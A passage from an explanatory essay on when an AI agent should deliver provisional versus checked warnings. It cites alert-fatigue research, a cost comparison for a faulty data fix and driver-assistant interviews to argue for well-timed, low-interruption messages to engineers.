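A provisional answer is pointless if the checked one will arrive before anyone can act. AI Consult, for example, replies in under three seconds. If it showed a provisional warning and then withdrew it, the clinician would have to read two messages instead of one.

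The agent should also withhold its suspicion if the person might act on it before the check is finished and doing so could cause lasting damage. In the earlier example, where a wrong fix overwrites customer records, acting on the first answer has an expected cost of $120,000, compared with $50,000 after three minutes of checking. The agent can still report what it knows and suggest a safe step.

An agent that monitors a service in the background must be more careful, because nobody has asked it a question. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that a warning given too early is more likely to be false, since the threat may disappear, and that people are less likely to comply with the next warning after a false one. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research in which people who had experienced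 frequent false alarms responded more slowly and less often. A weak sign of trouble can therefore be enough for the agent to start checking, even when it isn't enough to wake an engineer.

Finally, a message takes attention from whatever the person is doing. Some of the drivers Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed wanted a single summary when they had passengers or were playing music, and many wanted a way to mute the assistant. An engineer typing commands into a live server may want the same. The agent can leave its findings on the screen and interrupt her only if the findings show that she is about to make a mistake.
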